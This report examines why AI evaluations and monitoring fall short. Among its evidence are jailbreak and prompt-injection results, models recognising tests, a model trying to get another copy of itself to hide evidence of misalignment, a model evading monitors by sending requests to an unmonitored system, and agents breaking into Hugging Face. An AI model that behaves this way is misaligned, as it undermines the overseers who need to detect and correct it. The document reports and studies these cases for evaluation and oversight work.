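Trials are not independent when many of them are variations on a few situations. Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Opus 4.6 consisted of roughly 2,400 investigations based on about 770 starting instructions, each used three times. If none of the 2,400 had shown a given behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.13% on its rate. If repeats of one scenario nearly always end the same way, the effective sample is closer to 770 and the bound closer to 0.4%.

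Failures in use are also linked, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak is a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, and this one worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied.

The GPT-5.5 episode also shows what happens when the system changes after a test. OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's attack, but AISI could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. Littlewood and Strigini would want more evidence. They point out that a repair can introduce a new and worse fault, and that the only way to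 gain confidence in it seems to be to run the repaired system for a long time without failure. On a strict reading, the count of failure-free trials restarts with each model update.

Even if a test measures a low failure rate correctly, an attacker may still succeed by trying many times. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads while working. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of these attempts in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each new attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each attempt. OpenAI allows for this in a separate jailbreak test, where attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it withstands every attack within a fixed budget.

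### When the model recognises the test

The last condition was rarely a problem for people who tested flight software, because the software cannot detect that it is on a test bench. Some cars have recognised emissions tests, but only because engineers programmed them to. A language model can infer from the content of a task that it is probably being evaluated, which is called evaluation awareness, and it may then behave differently.

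A passed test can fail to rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it reason to think that a high score could lead to restrictions, such as a blocked release or the removal of the ability being tested. The model still answered with 99.6% accuracy on the main task, despite having an incentive to score below 50%. But according to OpenAI's system card, 52% of the samples from that condition contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of otherwise similar samples without the incentive. In some samples, the model identified the test as a sandbagging or deception evaluation.

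GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have done well because it recognised a trap. The score is consistent with both explanations, but only the second would be a reason to worry about how the model behaves when it sees no trap.

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because of the model's evaluation awareness but also for lack of time, according to its statement in Anthropic's system card. Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Preliminary tests found no serious misalignment but a high level of evaluation awareness, which the model expressed openly. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It added that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. A reader who knew only that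 Apollo had tested the model and found no serious misalignment would wrongly take the result as evidence of alignment.

AISI tested Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. The model mentioned the possibility of being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when AISI asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. Counting such mentions is the easiest way to measure evaluation awareness, but it can therefore give a falsely low figure.

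Models still showed awareness of being tested in September 2026. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra openly expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, given those rates of awareness and a testing period of only three days. Astra can also control its written reasoning much better than earlier models. When instructed to shape that reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, it complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Evaluators who look for awareness in a model's written reasoning therefore rely on text that newer models are increasingly able to control.

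A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in both directions. Astra often considered whether AISI's cybersecurity challenges were simulated. If it attacked outside projects only because it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. AISI warns against relying on that explanation, because other companies' models have wrongly declared parts of a real environment to be simulated before doing something out of bounds.

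Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they could have learned to evade detection. One of its reasons was an incident in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. On this view, a certifier cannot determine from test results alone whether behaviour has really improved. Evidence about why the results changed, for example from the training process, would help.

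A test also depends on the secrecy of its answers, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents obtained private grading material.

### Failing to find a capability

Regulators and developers often ask whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as break into a well-defended network. One success shows that it can. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it.

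Budget alone can make a large difference to a model's score. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. When it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and was still rising at the highest budget. AISI also saw performance keep rising with budget when it tested GPT-5.5. The scores therefore show what a model can do with a given budget, and are only lower bounds on what it could do with more. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success, because an attack that works once in fifty attempts is still a threat if attempts are cheap.

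*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations based on observed behaviour cannot set an upper limit on what a system can do. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, say that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. A model that fails a test may succeed after further training, or with better tools or a new way of prompting. It may also pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt.

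The main example is a test of whether models can exploit a common memory flaw in software. GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded in 5% of cases. With a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model succeeded in 71% on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts.

How much a passed test can rule out depends on where the danger comes from. For misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, since a developer can give testers versions without safety training or train a version specifically for the dangerous task. Testers lose this advantage if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A hostile state may also be better than the testers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart considered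 it extremely likely that evaluations at the time missed important routes to harm.

If the worry is that a misaligned model will act on its own, testers would have to be better than the model at finding its abilities. Further training can force a sandbagging model to show a skill when people have examples of the skill to train on, so it doesn't help with a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

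Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests give early warning. Developers' safety policies often assume that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear some time before the dangerous ones. But the dangerous abilities may follow too soon for a scheduled test to detect the precursors first, or a better harness could bring out both at once.

Read strictly, their argument is hard to dispute, because no finite number of failed attempts proves that something is impossible. They also make the stronger claim that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Whether that is true depends on the test. If testers have tried several harnesses, trained the model for the task and watched performance level off far below the dangerous point, they have learned a good deal about what an attacker with similar resources could achieve. Performance on AISI's cyber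 ranges had not levelled off, so those tests do not meet this standard.

Developers are finding it harder to argue that their models lack dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could rule this out for models that scored below certain levels on its benchmarks, but Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. The company then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools. However, the model more than doubled its standard performance in one test when it used an experimental harness. Anthropic said it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out the ability confidently.

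### Building a case from several kinds of evidence

If no single test is enough, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. The idea comes from other safety-critical industries. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the basic reason for it, which is that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit about what it covers. A safety case also shows which evidence supports which claim, so a critic can attack a particular step.

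Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 works this way. It argues that the model is unlikely to undermine the company's work or its safeguards, and it rests on four claims:

1. Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals.
2. Anthropic's assessment, including outside testing, found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.
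4. Its limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans, together with security and monitoring, makes ambitious harmful action very difficult.

METR (2026) reviewed the report, drawing partly on its own measurement of the model's time horizon and on preliminary results from unreleased tests.

The structure responds to evaluation awareness. A clean assessment would mean little if the model could have faked it, so the report argues separately that the model could not. But this is a claim about inability, the kind that Barnett and Thiergart say tests cannot establish. The part of the fourth claim about covert reasoning and long plans has the same weakness. If testers have underestimated the model, several parts of the case could fail together.

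If two arguments in a safety case each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 1% of the time. If both depend on the same underestimate of the model's abilities, the chance that both are wrong can stay close to 10%. Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view that, for conventional software, a good development record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. A safety case therefore gains most from evidence that could not be wrong for the same reason as the rest, such as evidence that a security measure would hold even against a more capable model.

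An inability argument is more credible when the developer states a margin, setting the limit well below the dangerous level to allow for better harnesses and larger budgets after the test. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models requires safety margins when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Code also requires testers to draw out a model's abilities in ways that minimise the risk of sandbagging.

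Known cases suggest how large such margins would have to be. Increasing the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59% in AISI's tests, and an experimental harness more than doubled it in Anthropic's. A threefold margin would have covered both, but the Naptime harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt success rate fourteenfold. A developer can justify a margin using the improvements seen so far, but nobody can guarantee that the next one won't be larger.

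### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a model in use avoids some of the weaknesses of testing before release, because the cases are real customer tasks and more arrive every day. If a model completes a million monitored tasks without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is three per million for cases representative of its use during that period.

OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. This follows its internal system, which sends serious alerts to people who can stop the work.

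The weak point is the monitor, because every failure that it misses counts as a clean trial. If it catches only a share r of the failures, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × r)

If a monitor catches half of all failures, the plausible failure rate doubles from three per million to six. This calculation assumes that the monitor misses failures at random. A model that can evade the monitor could produce many failures without triggering an alert.

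OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than its predecessor's did, and that the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to try. In one test, it redirected requests to an unmonitored system while carrying on with legitimate work, and presented the change as a narrow, permitted experiment. Monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better. In a set of sabotage tasks, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor with full access. OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade detection, and that in OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra stayed within security limits more often than its predecessor did.

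Monitoring also finds a failure only once it has begun. That is acceptable for many faults, such as a coding agent deleting files its owner can restore. It does not help with a harm that is too large or too fast to reverse after the first alert. Barnett and Thiergart add that a powerful misaligned model could cause such a harm during training or internal use, before the developer releases it.

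## What outside evaluators of AI models do and disclaim

AI developers test their own models, and a small group of outside bodies checks some of the results. The best known are METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). METR and AISI both said early on that they were not auditors or certifiers, because their access was limited, their contracts were restrictive and the science was immature. People still often take all three bodies for auditors or certifiers. Evaluators' access has since grown a lot, especially in the second half of 2026, when some began working inside Anthropic and agreed to do the same at OpenAI.

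### The early disclaimers

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, when it was still part of a research group called the Alignment Research Center. In 2024 it published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* because of confusion about whether it was an auditor. METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, for three reasons:

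- The work was under confidentiality agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.
- Nobody formally expected the findings to inform decisions about release.
- METR did not have the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

OpenAI had conceded the last point in its documentation for GPT-4. The evaluators saw several early versions but not the one OpenAI released, and they could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version and fine-tuning by the evaluators.

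The confidentiality agreements are the most serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on outside evaluations. METR could not have told the public if it had found something alarming, so its silence was not evidence that GPT-4 was safe.

UK AISI is a research body within the British government, not a regulator. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written about a year after the institute opened, calls the science "too nascent" for certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user could. Its automated tests did not mirror real use, and its human red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once.

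Time also limited AISI's testing. AISI allowed one to two weeks for light, automated testing, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for the deepest testing. By that standard, the three working days it had with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 were enough only for light testing. AISI saw other uses for its work, such as checking developers' claims, helping them fix weaknesses and keeping governments informed. It still had this text on its website in July 2026, with a note that it had changed its name from Safety Institute to Security Institute.

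Evaluators' access to models improved first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. But OpenAI could still have text removed from METR's public report on GPT-5 in August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the cuts included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm, but that they did not affect METR's conclusions. He considered it reasonable for OpenAI to review the report because METR did not intend it as robust formal oversight.

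METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it access and free use of their models. It asks the public for donations, and estimated in its November 2025 progress report that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR's list of model evaluations has 15 entries up to September 2026. It carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every evaluation of a closed model. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

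### Producing facts and judging them

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling misaligned AI, argues that people use "third-party risk assessment" for several different activities. He mainly distinguishes generating facts, such as measuring how often a model can break into a simulated network, from analysing evidence, such as reading a company's tests, security arrangements and arguments to judge how much risk remains. He classes the dangerous-capability tests of METR and AISI as fact generation. He finds it odd that writers on AI auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, so often treat the two activities as one, because the activities probably require different skills.

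An audit needs both, and a capability test by itself supplies only the facts.

Shlegeris also uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he does not mean as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they do not state. In such a report, an assessor who has read a company's secrets tells the public only that things look fine. This protects commercial information, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as the assessor's honesty. Readers of financial audits have to trust auditors in the same way.

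### Reviewing a developer's own argument

METR moved from testing models to analysing evidence in October 2025. Anthropic had argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it asked METR to review the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators read the full report, including confidential passages that Anthropic later removed, as well as a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams and samples of data from earlier tests. They also questioned key employees and asked whether any staff had blown the whistle about the report.

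METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would probably have changed the main conclusion, and METR raised none. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic fixed many of the problems between the two versions, though some of the issues in the published version were new. METR mainly objected that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests in the report would not reveal. It considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

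Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it had removed. METR found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, the public version disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4, but omitted the figure. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist.

This review comes close to an audit in form, because an outsider examined a company's claim using evidence that the public could not see. The criteria are the weak point, because Anthropic chose the claim and no outside standard specified how low a "very low" risk has to be. METR had to judge the argument by its own sense of what was convincing.

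In 2026 METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and then a section of a wider risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

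Anthropic planned changes to the report in response to METR's critical finding. METR issued an updated review based on the expected changes and promised another if the final text affected its opinion. The finding visibly affected the report's wording, but METR had no power to demand the revision, let alone to hold back a model.

### Four companies at once

All these reviews began with an argument that Anthropic had written. METR wrote its own assessment for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which of their non-public information it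 could disclose.

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as in a criminal case:

- Means covered the harmful actions the agents could take.
- Motive covered whether they might attempt such actions.
- Opportunity covered whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

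METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike in some of METR's earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes after their comments. METR nevertheless wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public learning of it, so readers cannot tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth company started and left.

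Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that this judgement was subjective.

METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies influenced the work. It required relatively strong grounds before objecting to a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the result would be of little help to a customer choosing between two of the four developers.

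Shlegeris explains why an evaluator might accept that. Comparisons put pressure on companies to do better, but they also give companies more reason to withhold secrets. Evaluators could mark companies down for secrecy, but when a project called AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind considered the rating less credible. If evaluators instead make their best guess, a company with unusually bad practices benefits from hiding them.

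### METR inside Anthropic

By September 2026 evaluators were asking for more than access to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why a test shortly before release comes too late:

- A model can do serious harm while a company uses it internally, before any release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.
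- The model may recognise the test.

Apollo cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that month to give evaluators continuous access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

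Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower publication rights.

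Anthropic, arguing for this arrangement as a developer, says it wants to be publicly accountable but that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore says evaluators should see the information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. In Shlegeris's terms, this is deliberate evidence-laundering. Anthropic adds that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they examine. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said tests must also be repeatable.

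METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

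METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny also reports that the main measurement, based on an index of benchmark scores, varied with the analysis. METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

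Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent evaluator could have read it differently, and the public could not tell who was right.

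Still, access let METR see something that no test of a released model could have shown. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement gave a firmer impression than the private version did, though it was not false.

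Gyges (2026) rejected the whole idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before Anthropic's announcement. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges can support the claim of closeness with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared office building hosts some of those employees.

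The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because a bank supervisor can rely on a regulator's powers, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. But in November METR published a conclusion that was less convenient for Anthropic than the company's own wording, so the lack of authority did not make the assessment worthless.

Readers can't infer from METR's other work what its team at Anthropic has seen. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about the unreleased models they study, which they refer to by codename.

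### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations that each have a defined task:

- Apollo Research examines whether models covertly work against their developers.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, analyses models during training.
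- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reviews the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions.

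A stricter rule applies to what employees tell the evaluators. Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule guards against publishing office rumours as fact, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if there is no record to support it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for further access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

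Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can share its findings about such models with the board committee but may not publish them. Risks from internal use were among Apollo's main reasons for wanting evaluators inside companies.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because the main readers of its findings are OpenAI's researchers.

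### The terms side by side

The table compares five arrangements. METR and Transluce accept no fee in any of them, so the payment column lists what the developers provide instead.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | What evaluators see | Who may redact or delay | Who pays | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Informal agreement | Early versions; no fine-tuning of GPT-4 | The companies; METR has no right to publish | No fee; computing credits | No formal effect on release |
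| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Anthropic's report, plus METR's questions | Full report, internal critique, staff interviews | Anthropic cuts its own report; METR comments on the cuts | No fee | Published disagreement; Anthropic may revise |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR, through a process worked out with the companies | Best internal models, raw reasoning, information on internal use | Companies control their own information and may leave silently | No fee | Private report to each company; public report on the industry |
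| METR inside Anthropic, 2026 | A question from METR's own proposal to developers | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic may redact but not veto; METR may disclose that it did | No fee; free use of models | A public conclusion |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, from December 2026 | Joint agreement; OpenAI decides on extra access | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI may request cuts; no results on internal-only models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Full version goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

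The other OpenAI pilots follow broadly similar rules on publication. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In every arrangement, the developer keeps some control over what the public can read. In 2023, the public learned only what the companies allowed. The main gain since then is that evaluators may disclose that information is missing and explain how much it matters. Readers of the November report on Anthropic, for example, know that the most informative evidence is absent and can lower their confidence accordingly.

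### Measured against an audit

Most of these assessments have no criteria, fixed in advance, that an outsider could apply. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a remedy, which is for developers to state specific safety claims that evaluators then try to verify or falsify. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI already works like this, with four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
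2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim is a good subject for an audit because it concerns past events, and a single counterexample in OpenAI's records would refute it. The fourth is about what would happen in cases that may not have occurred yet, so it calls for what ISO/IEC terms validation, which can show only that a claim is plausible. Developer-written claims also leave open who decides which claims are worth making. A company could satisfy all four claims and still have poor protection against misuse by its customers.

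The larger gap is in consequences, because a developer needs nothing from these evaluators to release a model. An adverse report therefore works only through embarrassment, the company's own conscience or pressure from others. In 2024 METR complained that it had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings. By late 2026 it had gained much of the right, but evaluators still have no duty to disclose except where an individual agreement creates one, such as Transluce's agreement to give its full findings to the board committee.

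Outside evaluators compare more favourably on technical depth. METR's agreement for its alignment assessment at OpenAI gives it access to a model at several stages of training and lets it choose its own searches and experiments within that training run. If METR finds something odd, it can change direction more freely than a laboratory testing kettles against a fixed standard.

The value of that depth depends on what limits outsiders' knowledge. Shlegeris suspects that in the most dangerous period, third parties will need to produce only a small share of the relevant facts, and companies will report the rest. If so, more outside testing would add less than better ways of checking what companies report. METR's comparison of Anthropic's private and public estimates is one such check. It required little new testing, but METR had to see the private version to make it.

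## How governments read and misread evaluation results

Officials often learn about an evaluation from a company announcement, a news story or a briefing note, and each writer along the way has to shorten it. For example, METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On 20 November, Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, wrote that, according to METR's study, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, and that the study had raised fears of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.

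The news item kept the word "might" and mentioned the heavy redactions. It left out the wide range around the estimate, the restriction to well-specified tasks and METR's guess that AI had caused only about 80% of the speed-up. On that guess, AI alone accounted for a rise from 1 to about 1.8, rather than to 2. Such omissions are normal in a short article, but an official who writes a briefing from it cannot restore the missing details. The minister who reads the briefing then acts on a broader and firmer claim than METR made.

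### METR's time-horizon chart

METR's best-known product is a chart of models' time horizons against their release dates. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. One such mistake is confusing the length of the tasks with the time a model can work alone.

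Time horizon estimates are least precise for the newest models, which interest governments most. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally. The test contains few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks, according to *how to game the metr plot*. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train towards them, even by accident. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models also fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

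METR's paper measured technical and reasoning tasks, mostly from software engineering, so it did not forecast AI's abilities at work in general. But *interpreting the metr time horizons post* reports that many people read the paper as predicting that, within five years, AI could do anything a person can do remotely in a month.

Equal steps on the time-horizon chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

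The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between people. The doubling time could also be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

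A government can therefore cite the chart as evidence that AI is quickly getting better at software tasks. A law that applied to models above a 12-hour horizon would be harder to justify, because we cannot tell from the data whether Opus 4.6 is above or below that threshold.

### Rankings and the Commission's own review

Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks help to determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and should inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, has examined how well benchmarks suit these roles. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and sorted the problems into nine groups.

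Some of these problems begin with the data. One study in the review found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains. Other problems concern money and competition. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark. A ranking alone does not show what first place cost, or whether a customer could afford the same performance.

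The review also cites research finding that scores on AI safety benchmarks rise strongly with models' general capabilities. The researchers called the resulting danger "safetywashing". A developer can move up a ranking based on these benchmarks by making its model more capable without making it any safer, so an official who assumes the top-ranked model is the safest may be mistaking capability for safety.

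Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need the same scrutiny as the models they test. Their review method works well for finding kinds of problems but cannot show how common each one is. They started from one well-known critique, followed its references and the papers that cited it, and generally left out papers that proposed or applied benchmarks. The review also ends in 2024, so it covers little of the work on AI agents.

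### Failures and missing results

A low score shows what testers got from a model with a certain setup and budget, yet people read it as the limit of what AI can do. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, describes people who said that AI would not match humans at particular tasks, were proven wrong, and kept looking for reasons to ignore its growing abilities. Manheim considers ignoring evaluations as big a mistake as trusting them.

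Cotra's forecasts show how quickly a measured maximum can go out of date. In mid-January 2026, METR's longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she called her forecasts much too conservative. A ministry that had planned around five hours would have been wrong within weeks. But METR's figure in November, on a different set of tasks, was up to 27 hours, which is close to her January median, so one surprising score was a poor reason to abandon the forecast.

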